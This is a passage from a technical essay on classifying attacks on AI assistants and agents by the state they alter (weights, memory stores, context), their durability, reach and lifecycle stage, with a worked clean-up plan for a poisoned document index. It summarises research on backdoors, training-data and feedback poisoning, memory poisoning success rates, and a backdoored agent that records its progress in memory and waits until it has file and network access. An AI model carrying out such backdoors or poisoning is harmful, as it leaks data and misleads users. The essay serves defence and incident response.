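They also tested whether repairing one kind of state helps with another. After unlearning alone, 83.4% of later actions still used invalid information because stored summaries and cached results contained it. Repairing the store alone reduced that share to zero but left the adapter almost unchanged, with 12.5% of the unwanted data suppressed, compared with 8.7% before any repair. Only combining unlearning with store repair fixed both the adapter and the store.

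In that experiment the researchers knew which data the model had to forget. A defender who suspects a backdoor often knows neither the data nor the trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place. Several methods published in 2026 try to remove backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) looks for a direction along which the trigger strongly shifts the model's internal activity, then edits the weights to remove that direction. The researchers tested this on two models with about 4 billion parameters, three malicious behaviours and two types of trigger. One of the methods they compared it with requires the defender to know the trigger, because it fine-tunes the model on prompts that contain it.

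*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second, dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then training the model to ignore it. Different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, so removing the known one may also weaken the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines this interaction by planting eight backdoors in a model and removing one at a time. Some are pairs with related effects, such as switching the answer to French or to German. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's aim would have to guess which dummy backdoor to plant.

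It is also hard to prove that unlearning worked. Ding and colleagues cite Spohn and colleagues, who used rephrased prompts to recover a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned. Other work in the survey by Ding and colleagues shows that a dishonest provider can keep the influence of deleted data and still pass verification.

A vendor's repair to its own weights does not change the copies other people have downloaded. A company that has built its own model on released weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, would have to repeat the repair on that model.

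### A clean-up after two months

Suppose someone adds a document with the false closing day to one company's index on March 1, and an administrator finds it on May 1. At the earlier rate of 400 sessions a month, about 800 of the company's 80,000 sessions have read it. Suppose that the assistant saved a note from one in ten of these, which makes 80 notes in private memories. It also used the document to write a welcome guide for new staff, and the guide is now in the index. The company could proceed in this order:

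1. **Copy the index, the memories and the logs** to a place where the assistant can't write. Later steps will destroy evidence of who added the document and when.
2. **Withdraw the document from search** and pause any background process that turns old chats into memories. Then run a search to check that the document no longer comes back.
3. **List the sessions that read it**, using the retrieval logs. The list should start on March 1, when the document entered the index, even if the first complaint came in late April.
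4. **List what those sessions wrote**, including the 80 notes, the welcome guide, summaries, skill files and any adapter trained on the chats. Then do the same for sessions that read any of these, and continue until a round finds nothing new.
5. **Withdraw everything on the list at once**, and switch off the adapter. If the company repaired entries one at a time, the assistant could copy the error from a remaining note into a repaired summary.
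6. **List the effects outside the system**, such as emails and bookings. People should correct these individually, because rerunning the sessions could repeat the actions.
7. **Delete or rebuild the withdrawn entries.** Notes with no other source can go. The assistant can regenerate the welcome guide from the remaining documents, and a person should review entries that mix the error with useful information.
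8. **Test before restoring.** Testers should ask about the library in new sessions, in several wordings and from several employees' accounts. Entries that pass can return to service.
9. **Close the way in**, for instance with a write gate on the shared site.

Step 4 may be impossible for private memories if administrators aren't allowed to read them. The company would then have to ask the affected employees to check their own. Under the earlier assumption of an independent 1% chance per session, about 660 people would have encountered the document by May 1.

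Restoring the index and all memories from a snapshot taken on February 28 would remove the document and everything derived from it from the stores in one step. It would also discard everything the other 79,200 sessions had saved, so tracing is usually better if the logs are complete. If the company keeps retrieval logs for only 30 days, it can identify about 400 of the 800 sessions. For the March sessions, it would have to search the memories for every wording of the error, or restore the snapshot and lose what the other sessions had saved.

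## Where does classification by state break down?

Cleaning up after an attack begins with finding out which state it changed. But some attacks change nothing lasting, and others use several kinds of state. The kind of state can also mislead about how long the harm lasts or how many people it reaches.

### Attacks that leave the system as it was

Classifying attacks by state is of little use to a defender when the harm comes from what the system gives away or lets through. An attacker can send a model thousands of questions and train a copy on the answers, trick a model into repeating private data from its training set, or get a disguised email past a frozen spam filter. None of these attacks changes the model itself. Strictly speaking, they do change the context, because the attacker's questions and emails are part of it, so the label "context" is correct.

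Attacks on privacy often do not target the state that agents retain. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks in teams of agents, sorts 32 classes of attack into six families, and only one family, with five classes, targets that state. The others mostly manipulate an agent's instructions, tools or reasoning, or exploit the trust between agents.

Sorting by state can be defended as a scheme for attacks that alter how a system behaves. For attacks that aim to extract data, a defender can ask which state the attacker read instead of which state changed. Anyone who can query a model has some chance of extracting data memorised in its weights, whereas a user's private memory should leak only to someone who gets into that user's sessions or benefits from a faulty search.

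A system that an attack leaves unchanged also keeps its weakness, so the same disguise may get emails past the filter every day until the vendor changes the filter. For these attacks, the useful duration to record is how long the weakness lasts.

### Temporary changes with permanent effects

Suppose an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction and sends $10,000 to the attacker. When the session ends, the context disappears, and no persistent store has changed. By durability and blast radius, this is about as small as an attack can be, but the money may be gone for good. Similarly, an attacker who steals a password still has it after the session closes.

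The difference lies in what the agent is able to do. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on models in use, separates attacks that succeed through harmful output from attacks that need the model to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the conditions for a backdoored agent to leak a secret as

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

where ∧ means "and". The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the behaviour (T), the agent must have authority to act (A), there must be a permitted route out (E), and the attacker must be able to receive the result (R). The leak fails if any one of the five is missing. Four of them don't depend on whether the malicious behaviour came from the weights, a store or the context.

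The same analysis compares one malicious behaviour in different settings. In a chat-only product it may produce nothing worse than suspicious text, and in a read-only sandbox it may fail harmlessly, but with command-line access and cloud credentials it can be destructive. Even a backdoor in the weights can stay harmless indefinitely if the agent has no authority to do what the attacker wants.

Durability therefore has to mean how long the change influences the system, and an incident record needs a separate entry for effects outside the system. Knowing which kind of state changed still helps investigators. If only the context changed, they can confine their search to one session and whatever it wrote or sent. But cleaning up afterwards is too late to stop the payment, so the defence has to act before it, for example by requiring a person's approval.

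### Weights that reach few people and text that reaches everyone

An attack that changes weights can reach fewer people than one that changes only plain text. LoRA, a common type of adapter studied in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), leaves the base model's weights frozen, so a poisoned adapter trained for one company could reach at most 40,000 of the invented vendor's sessions a month. A malicious line in the shared system prompt could reach all 20 million, 500 times as many.

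An adapter's reach also depends on who distributes it, since the same kind of file might serve one customer or thousands of strangers. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), people can download adapters from sharing sites such as Hugging Face and use them immediately, with no institutional review. An attacker can also merge one backdoored adapter with other people's popular adapters without further training.

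Weights can also be short-lived. Test-time training adapts a model to its current input by updating its parameters while it answers. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a small network that reads a query and generates adapter weights for it. A harmful update made this way may last for only one query, which is shorter than most conversations. An attacker who corrupted the small network would make a much longer-lasting change.

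The system prompt seems to fit two categories. The model receives it as part of the context, but the vendor stores it and reloads it in every session, so a malicious edit outlasts any one conversation and can affect many users. It makes sense to classify a change by where the system keeps it rather than by how the model receives it. The stored prompt would then count as a persistent store.

Chat templates are harder to classify. A chat template is a small file that comes with a model and arranges the conversation in the format the model expects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an altered template can change prompts without changing the model's weights. The altered template reaches everyone who downloads that copy of the model, yet a signature that covers only the weights would still be valid. Counting the template as a persistent store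 fits the definitions, but a company that replaced only the weights would leave the altered template in place.

For all of these cases, the defender has to count the people who share the state, because its kind gives only a first guess.

### A backdoor that keeps its place in memory

Some attacks need two kinds of state. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that an agent cannot finish in a single session. In their main example, an agent has to collect information from a file and send it out, but it never has file access and network access in the same session. They trained the behaviour into the weights and let the agent record its progress in memory, so that it could wait until it had the access it needed.

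They describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a set of rules in which the current state and the current observation together determine the next state and the action:

(s, σ) → (δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ))

Here s is the stage the attack has reached, which the agent reads from its memory store. The observation σ includes which tools are available in this session. The function δ gives the next stage, which the agent writes back to the store, and λ gives the action. The weights hold the rules, including one to keep the stage unchanged and wait if the necessary tool is missing.

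Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the backdoored model, a victim downloads it, and the attacker then needs to show the agent a trigger only once. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Every session started with a fresh context, and the software loaded the agent's memory automatically. Besides the main program, they tried a version with an alternative source of information, one that restarts if the collected record is out of date, and one that waits until it has observed three separate conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out every step correctly.

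| Program | Sessions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect, then send | 5 | 82.7% | 71.7% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| Alternative source | 5 | 74% | 82% | 88% | 99% |
| Repeat if out of date | 7 | 66% | 26% | 90% | 91% |
| Wait for three conditions | 3 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The main program also worked in 85% of runs with each of two Qwen models in OpenClaw, though with controlled tools. Without the trigger, the four models in the main test took some step of the attack in 0% to 7.3% of runs and attempted the final step in at most 0.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point. On a simulated shopping task, the Llama model's score fell from 55.3 to 42.4 while the other three models improved, so ordinary testing might expose the Llama model but not the others.

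Dai and colleagues also tested each step separately, starting the agent with a correct record of its progress. The individual steps succeeded in 95% to 100% of sessions. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, the Llama model would complete the whole program about 96% of the time and the smaller Qwen model about 88%, but the actual rates were 82.7% and 71.7%. Part of the gap may come from different sampling settings in the two tests, and part may come from the agent's memory, since in the full runs it had to rely on notes it had written itself.

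In another test, the researchers left one step out of the training. The agent then failed at that step in every session but could still carry out most of the others. Removing one learned behaviour from the weights could therefore break the chain, although a defender would have to know which behaviour to look for.

Such an attack is awkward to put under a single label. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Agents of Chaos*, which classifies 284 attacks on agents from 98 sources. One of these was a backdoor that takes effect when the agent uses a tool. One coder classed it as an attack on tools and the other as a backdoor. They settled on backdoor because their rule is to classify an attack by the cause of the compromise, not by where the harm appears. The same rule would make the stateful attack a backdoor, and the main label would not show that it depends on memory.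 Their scheme also defines backdoors more broadly than most others, since it includes dormant rules in skills, tools and chat templates.

Sorting by state copes better if it allows two entries and notes that the attack needs both. Let D_w be the time the malicious behaviour stays in the weights and D_s the time the progress record stays in the store. One run of the attack can continue only while both exist, so its durability is

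D = min(D_w, D_s)

Clearing the memory would reset the attack, which would then need the trigger again. Replacing the model with a clean one would leave a progress record that the new model isn't trained to follow, though the memory might still contain information the agent had collected. These are predictions from the attack's design, because Dai and colleagues didn't evaluate any defence. They recommend auditing behaviour and data flows across sessions, and warn that separating conversations isn't enough while memory or shared files connect them.

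### Stored text that becomes weights

Stored content can also move from one kind of state to another, since poisoned notes can reach the weights if a developer trains on them. Xu and colleagues add that the compromise may then cause wider damage and be harder to undo.

Training can carry an attack from one model to another. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes work in which a prompt injection corrupts a "teacher" agent while developers record its behaviour. A "student" model trained on the recordings then learns the malicious behaviour. The injection lasts for one session of the teacher, but its effect is stored in the student's weights.

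An ordinary user's feedback may be enough to change a model's weights, because companies periodically train on users' ratings of answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who can only write prompts and give a thumbs up or down. The attacker gets the model to produce a false statement and then rates it highly. Once the company trains on that rating, the model can repeat the falsehood to other users.

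To find out how much such training can change a model, Hillel and colleagues first put poisoned examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a general ability test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They treat these rates as an upper bound, and also report that a few hundred interactions from an unprivileged user can be enough to plant false claims. But one poisoned example in ten is a lot, and a single user's share of a large company's feedback would normally be much smaller.

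Xu and colleagues recommend recording the origin of every note used for training and blocking an update if it makes the model worse at its ordinary tasks or less resistant to attack. The near-identical ability scores in the feedback experiment suggest that testing only ordinary tasks would miss this kind of poisoning.

When an attack changes more than one state, the classification can record a chain of changes with separate dates. Suppose an assistant saves the false note about the Millbrook library on March 1, the vendor trains an adapter for the company on its notes on April 15, and the employee deletes the note on May 1. The note lasted two months and could reach 20 sessions a month. One note might not be enough to teach the adapter the error, but if it were, the error could then reach 40,000 sessions a month and would continue after May 1. Either copy alone can produce the wrong answer,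 so the total durability runs from the first write to the removal of the last copy. Deleting the note on April 14 would have prevented the second change.

Some systems fall between persistent stores and weights because they train the component that chooses which memories to return, without changing the memories or the model that writes the answers. An attack on that component could bring a false entry to the top of every search, and a person who read through the entries would find nothing new. Xu and colleagues classify a search policy that learns from experience as a form of learning, because they go by which state changed, not by whether it is called memory. The component fits best with the weights, although an attack on it may affect only one user.

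### Recording the two measures directly

These cases suggest that it would be simpler to record the durability and blast radius of each change than to infer them from its location. Some researchers already record part of this. Chu's threat model has a separate entry for persistence, but with only two values, one-shot and persistent. Truong-Le and colleagues record whether each attack's influence outlasts the first interaction or spreads to other agents, independently of the attack's main class.

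Their results support keeping the entries separate. Of the 34 attacks they class as poisoning of memory or retrieval, 15 (44%) have persistent control as a goal. An attacker may poison a store only to get one wrong answer. Much work remains on recording persistence. They publish the agreement between coders for the main class (79%) and several other fields, but not for persistence. The published list of fields in their proposed standard reporting form includes the carrier, insertion point, activation condition and impact, but not persistence.

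A useful record would give numbers with units, such as 2,000 users and 61 days, and mark each as measured or estimated. The same format would work for the one-company adapter and the vendor-wide prompt without any special rule. An attack that uses several states would get one line for each state.

Durability is hard to measure directly because defenders remove changes when they find them. The false document in the clean-up example stayed in the index from March 1 to May 1, so its durability was at least 61 days, but the dates don't show how much longer it would have lasted. To predict that, the administrator has to know that the index keeps documents until somebody deletes them, which is a property of that kind of state.

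Administrators can also identify the kind of state sooner. As soon as they discover the document, they know it is in the company's index and can assume that up to 2,000 people are at risk. It may take them days to learn from the logs which sessions read it. The early estimate is good enough for deciding what to withdraw first, and they can replace it with measured figures later.

Finally, two changes with the same reach and duration can need different repairs. A poisoned adapter for one company and a false note in a memory shared across that company can each reach 40,000 sessions a month and last indefinitely. An administrator can delete the note, but the adapter has to be switched off and retrained. Measured reach and duration should therefore decide how urgent a change is, while the kind of state gives a first estimate and determines how to repair it.

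### Scoring an attack by the loss it causes

Durability and blast radius don't measure how bad each harmful session is, and neither does the attack success rate. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, propose scoring attacks on memory by the loss they cause. They give each task several checks and define the loss as the share that fails:

L = 1 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m

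Each c is a score from 0 to 1 for one of the m checks. They run the same task with the altered memory and with a clean one, and average the difference:

CMR = E[L_edited − L_clean]

The result is called "counterfactual memory regret". A score of 0.10 means that the change raises the share of requirements the agent fails by 10 percentage points.

In one test, an agent had to email a client a summary and the minutes of a meeting. The test checked whether the email went to the right person, contained the summary and had the file attached. With a false address in memory, the agent sent the email to the wrong person but passed the other two checks, which lowered its score by 0.33. This happened in all 30 pairs of runs, which covered six kinds of memory.

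Choosing by success can lead to a different attack than choosing by loss. Zou and colleagues used three methods to choose from a fixed set of small edits to an agent's memory.

| How they chose the edit | Attack success rate | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.6% | 0.683 |
| Highest success rate | 75.3% | 0.696 |
| Greatest loss | 71.3% | 0.783 |

Choosing edits by success raised the success rate by almost 18 points but hardly changed the loss. Choosing them by loss raised the success rate by four points less but did considerably more damage. A defender who ranked these edits by success rate would therefore place some of the most damaging ones too low.

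The success rate in this study counts tasks that the agent completes with a clean memory but fails with a poisoned one, and ignores the reverse. One older attack on GPT-4o had a success rate of 13.6% but a score of −0.097, meaning that the agent did slightly better on average with the poisoned memory. The margin of error is wide enough that the true effect may be zero, but the 13.6% figure is misleading either way.

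The measure is also useful for comparing defences. Averaged over two benchmarks, the researchers' own attack on GPT-4o scored 0.479 with no defence and 0.442 with a filter on incoming text. Auditing the stored memories lowered the score to 0.261, and adding checks on origin and requests for confirmation lowered it to 0.210.

But the score depends heavily on the checks. In the email test each check counts equally, so sending confidential minutes to a stranger counts as a loss of 0.33. Writing to the right client but forgetting both the summary and the file would count as a loss of 0.67, although most companies would much prefer that mistake. Zou and colleagues repeated their comparison with double weight for tasks that involve money, outside tools or irreversible actions. Their attack still scored highest, but doubling a weight is a small correction when one task loses a few dollars and another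 loses a company's savings. They also state that a score applies only to the tasks and the definition of loss they chose.

The score also doesn't include duration or reach. For a rough total, a defender could multiply it by the number of later tasks that resemble the tested ones. A private note with a score of 0.3 that affects 20 such tasks a month causes the equivalent of 6 failed tasks, while a company document with a score of 0.05 that affects 400 causes the equivalent of 20. In principle, the same paired comparison would work for a poisoned adapter, with the clean adapter as the baseline, so changes to weights and stores could be measured on one scale.

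| Hard case | Example | Problem with sorting by state | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lasting changes | Evasion, model extraction, reading out private data | "Context" is correct but unhelpful | Record which state the attacker read and how long the weakness stays open |
| Brief change, permanent harm | A payment or leaked password from one session | Durability and reach are both minimal, but the loss may be large | Record outside effects separately and limit what the agent may do |
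| State and reach come apart | An adapter for one company; a vendor's system prompt | A change to weights reaches 2,000 users, and a change to text reaches a million | Count the users who share the state |
| Several states at once | A backdoor that keeps its progress in memory | No single label is enough | Record each state; a run of the attack ends when either part is gone |
| Text becomes weights | Training on agent notes or user feedback | Deleting the source after training leaves the learned change | Record linked changes with separate dates; the harm can last as long as any copy |
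| Equal success, unequal harm | Two false entries in the same memory | Neither the state nor the success rate measures the damage | Score the loss against a clean memory, with weights that reflect real costs |

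## What does the stage still tell a defender once the changed state is known?

Even when an incident record gives the changed state, its reach and its duration, the lifecycle stage adds a rough date for the attack. A defender can compare that date with the checks that people have already run.

Suppose the vendor of the invented assistant tests a new model in January and releases it on February 1. If a backdoor entered the weights in December, the testers had it in front of them, and a clean result is some evidence against it. If somebody altered the weights in March, the January result is no evidence either way. Let π be the probability of a backdoor before testing and d the probability that the tests expose one that is present. After a clean result, the probability becomes

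π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

If π is 2% and d is 50%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If the change was made after the tests, d is zero, so the probability stays at 2%.

Knowing the stage also helps a defender identify the check that let the change through and the people who can fix it. The stage is useful before an attack too, because a security team planning next year's checks has no altered state to examine but knows when data will arrive, when the model will ship and who handles each step.

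The argument about dates is weak when d, the chance that testing catches the backdoor, is small. For the invented backdoor with a one-in-a-million trigger, 10,000 tests put d at about 1%, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 2% to 1.98%. Ordinary quality tests may do no better. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Once trained as agents, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary command-line requests. For a well-hidden backdoor, a clean release test is therefore almost as uninformative as a test run too early.

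### The same weights, before and after release

Suppose the assistant has wrongly learned that the Millbrook library is closed on Mondays. The error may have been in the vendor's training data before release. Or a company may have fine-tuned the released model on its own documents, including one with the error, and now runs the resulting adapter. In both cases the changed state is the weights, and employees get the same wrong answer.

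| | Before release, through training data | After release, through one company's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text on pages that the vendor collects, or a position at the vendor or a data contractor | A way to add examples to the company's data, or to supply the adapter |
| Who runs the gate | The vendor | The company, and also the vendor if it hosts the fine-tuning |
| Could release tests have seen the change? | Yes, if a test set it off | No |
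| Durability | Until the vendor retires the model, unless later training weakens the change | Until the company retrains the adapter or switches it off |
| Blast radius | One million users | 2,000 users |
| Repair | The vendor restores a clean checkpoint or tries unlearning, then replaces every copy | The company goes back to the released model |

Every row differs, so "weights" alone describes the problem poorly. An administrator can find out which case applies by switching off the adapter and asking the question again. If the assistant still gives the wrong day, the fault is in the vendor's model, and the other 499 companies may have it too.

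Some of these differences depend on who ran the training rather than when. Fendley and colleagues separate data poisoning, in which the victim trains on the attacker's data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over the result. Both can happen after release. A company that trained its own adapter can search the training data for the cause, but a company that downloaded a poisoned adapter has no data to search.

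Timing also affects how long a change lasts, because a change made early has to survive all the training that follows. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pre-training data to make models favour one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned the models on clean instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. An adapter deployed straight after poisoned training goes through no later training that could weaken the effect. But clean training doesn't reliably remove a planted change, since the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training survived it.

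### What it costs to poison a training set

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* changed the usual estimate of how much poisoned data a pre-training attack needs. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents each. The 72 include models of the two smaller sizes trained on half and double the usual amount of text, and three runs of every configuration.

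The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The poisoned share of the training data is

share = n × L / T

where n is the number of malicious documents, L their average length in tokens and T the number of training tokens. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same share at both sizes, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. The researchers' explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

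They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. The number of poisoned examples also determined the outcome for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that small numbers of poisoned examples often determine success in other fine-tuning studies. The two stages therefore differ less in the number of examples needed than in who can contribute them. Anyone can publish a web page, while fine-tuning data usually comes from a company's own staff or contractors.

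The result applies to backdoors but not to every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines the general loss of quality on clean text, where the variable is the poisoned share of the data.

Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and the October 2025 researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with a harder behaviour, issuing a malicious command, but needed roughly 500,000 short documents to reach a success rate of about 92%. The table shows the results with fewer documents, using a rare string as the trigger. Each figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the training.

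| Model size | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | Not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, so small differences are probably noise.

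These documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them hold around 500,000 tokens, a little more than the 250 longer documents in the October 2025 experiments. Similar amounts of poisoned text reliably produced one behaviour but barely produced the other. This is consistent with the near-constant result, which is about how the required number of documents changes with model size, but it means that the required number is not 250 for every backdoor.

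An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's web pages, simulating the comments so as not to disturb real sites. They multiplied three rates:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The rate depends on three shares: the share of crawled web pages with a comment section, the share of planted comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of those that pass a typical series of filters. At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final set has to try about 190,000 pages, of which only some 6,300 would have a comment section. The 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take about 370 million pages.

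Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of poison that makes a model produce gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims about companies. So the backdoor that is easiest to teach may also be the easiest to remove before training. The attacker also gets little feedback, because nobody outside the vendor can check whether the documents worked until the model is available.

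### One instruction read once, another saved

The second comparison holds the stage fixed and returns to the planted web page, whose instruction either disappears when the session ends or stays in an employee's memory store for 90 days.

| | One-off prompt injection | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text that the assistant reads | The same, but the assistant must also save it |
| Who runs the gate | The operator, with input filters and limits on tools | The operator, who can also check writes and retrieved entries |
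| Could release tests have seen the change? | No, but they could measure how often the model follows such text | No, but they could measure how often the assistant saves such text |
| Durability | Until the session ends | 90 days |
| Blast radius | One session | One user, about 60 sessions |
| Repair | End the session and correct any outside effects | Also delete the note and whatever the system derived from it |

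The two columns are nearly the same in the first three rows, where the stage helps, and differ a great deal in the last three, where it doesn't.

Release tests could have found the weakness in either case, but not the text, which nobody had written yet. In the comparison by Dash and colleagues, malicious text entered memory in 34% of attempts on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. A company could run that comparison before choosing an agent, while both memories were still empty.

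The attacker in these tests was an outsider who could not read or edit the memory, change the agent's instructions or pose as its user, and did not know which model the agent ran on. On average, the attacker needed about three attempts for each successful write with OpenClaw and one and a half with HERMES. For a write that also influenced a later session, the attacker needed about 20 attempts with OpenClaw and a little over two with HERMES. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that can steer later answers after a single interaction.

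These numbers are far smaller than 190,000 web pages, but a private memory belongs to one person. Spread over the invented vendor's million users, 190,000 pages come to about 0.2 attempts per user, compared with 2 to 20 for a poisoned memory. Poisoning the weights may therefore take less effort per person if the attacker only wants gibberish. A malicious command takes 370 million pages, or 370 attempts per user, so the memory attack takes far less effort. Poisoning a web page and attacking an agent take different amounts of effort, so only the large gaps are meaningful. The memory attacker can also choose a victim and may get a result within days.

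Access differs because, as Xu and colleagues point out, outside text must go through training to reach the weights but can reach a store without it.

Whether a memory attack works can depend on what the memory already holds, not only on the attacker's access. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records and keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the agent look up the wrong patient. When the memory started empty, the attack worked in 62% of trials with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 7% and 0%. Raising the number of attack messages from two to four made little difference.

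The experiment covered only one pair of patients, and the effect is not universal. Xu, Zhu and colleagues saw almost no protection from 100 harmless records, perhaps because those records did not compete with the planted policy. Still, the experiment suggests that defenders could divide stages more finely. A store may be much easier to poison in its first week than after a few months of honest use, so an operator could load verified records or restrict writes when a new assistant goes live.

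### Why standards, audits and teams follow the stages

The stage of an attack largely determines who must act and when. Google's *Risks* assigns the controls for each risk to the model's creator, to the company that builds products on it (the "model consumer"), or to both. In the invented example, the 500 companies can't vet the vendor's training data, and the vendor can't review every document on their shared sites. Responsibility passes from the vendor to the companies at release, so dividing attacks by stage roughly matches how contracts divide responsibility. The division is less clear when a company fine-tunes the model, because it then becomes a creator too.

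Auditors need to examine something that is fixed as of a known date. A finished weights file works, because a hash can later prove that it is the file they examined. An agent's memory changes with every session, so an audit of its contents is out of date within a day. Auditors can still check the rules for writing to the memory, which change less often.

Much existing guidance is already organised by stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (2024) groups measures against malicious use this way, from incentives for ethical data collection to human oversight of high-risk applications. Sorting by stage can also expose gaps. MIT analysed AI governance documents by lifecycle stage and concluded that current approaches tend to favour downstream controls over early intervention. Sorting by state would hide that imbalance, because vetting a web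 crawl and screening a customer's fine-tuning data would both count as protecting the weights.

However, people can often best prevent an attack at a different stage from the one at which it occurs. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* accounts for this by recording where each risk enters, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it. Prompt injection, for example, originates in the model itself and shows up while the model is in use. Google recommends filtering inputs and outputs, but also training and evaluating the model to resist such attacks. A company that classified prompt injection as a "deployment" risk and assigned it only to the operations team would leave out the vendor's part of the work.

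The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025) labels each of 15 risks with the stages it affects, the type of harm and the least access an attacker needs. It uses eight stages, from planning to maintenance. It assigns prompt injection to runtime. It assigns data poisoning to data preparation, training and maintenance, because poisoning can recur whenever a vendor retrains. CoSAI assigned stages according to where a risk enters, where it appears and where mitigation works best, so its stage label combines three questions that Google keeps separate.

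CoSAI's access labels describe prompt injection as open to outsiders and ordinary users, and data poisoning as requiring a place in the supply chain, elevated privileges or a position at a service provider. Graf and colleagues' estimate casts doubt on the data poisoning entry, because someone who comments on a public web page has a place in the supply chain only in a very loose sense. The 15 risks don't yet cover weaknesses in retrieval indexes, and no label covers how long a change lasts or how many people it reaches. CoSAI advises organisations to apply the map by role, which makes the access and stage labels more useful than they would be to one central team.

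In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) sort attacks first by the attacker's objective. They list 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and leave out step-by-step procedures because these change too quickly. The lifecycle is one of five design principles behind the list, along with attention to harmful content, to teams of agents and their tools, to media other than text, and to the needs of different readers. They include the lifecycle because a defence that works in one phase may be useless in another. Their version runs from data collection to incident response, so it also covers the clean-up after an attack.

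The framework assigns each technique one main objective, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques serve several. For example, they list prompt injection between agents under goal hijacking, but it can also help an attacker steal data or gain privileges. Objectives help a company decide what to test for, but they are less useful in the first hours of an incident, when an employee who gets the wrong closing day for a library can't tell whether anyone intended it. Chang and colleagues also compare their own framework with four alternatives and give it full marks on all seven dimensions, which isn't a neutral assessment.

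A separate part of the framework covers the supply chain, with 22 types of threat in four groups. One group, model manipulation and tampering, includes poisoned training data, altered weights and malicious adapters. These attacks happen at different times and get past different people, but all of them change the weights, so the group is in effect defined by the state changed. A defender who finds one of these attacks still needs to know when it happened to decide whether to call the team that collected the data, the people who store the model files or whoever installed the adapter.
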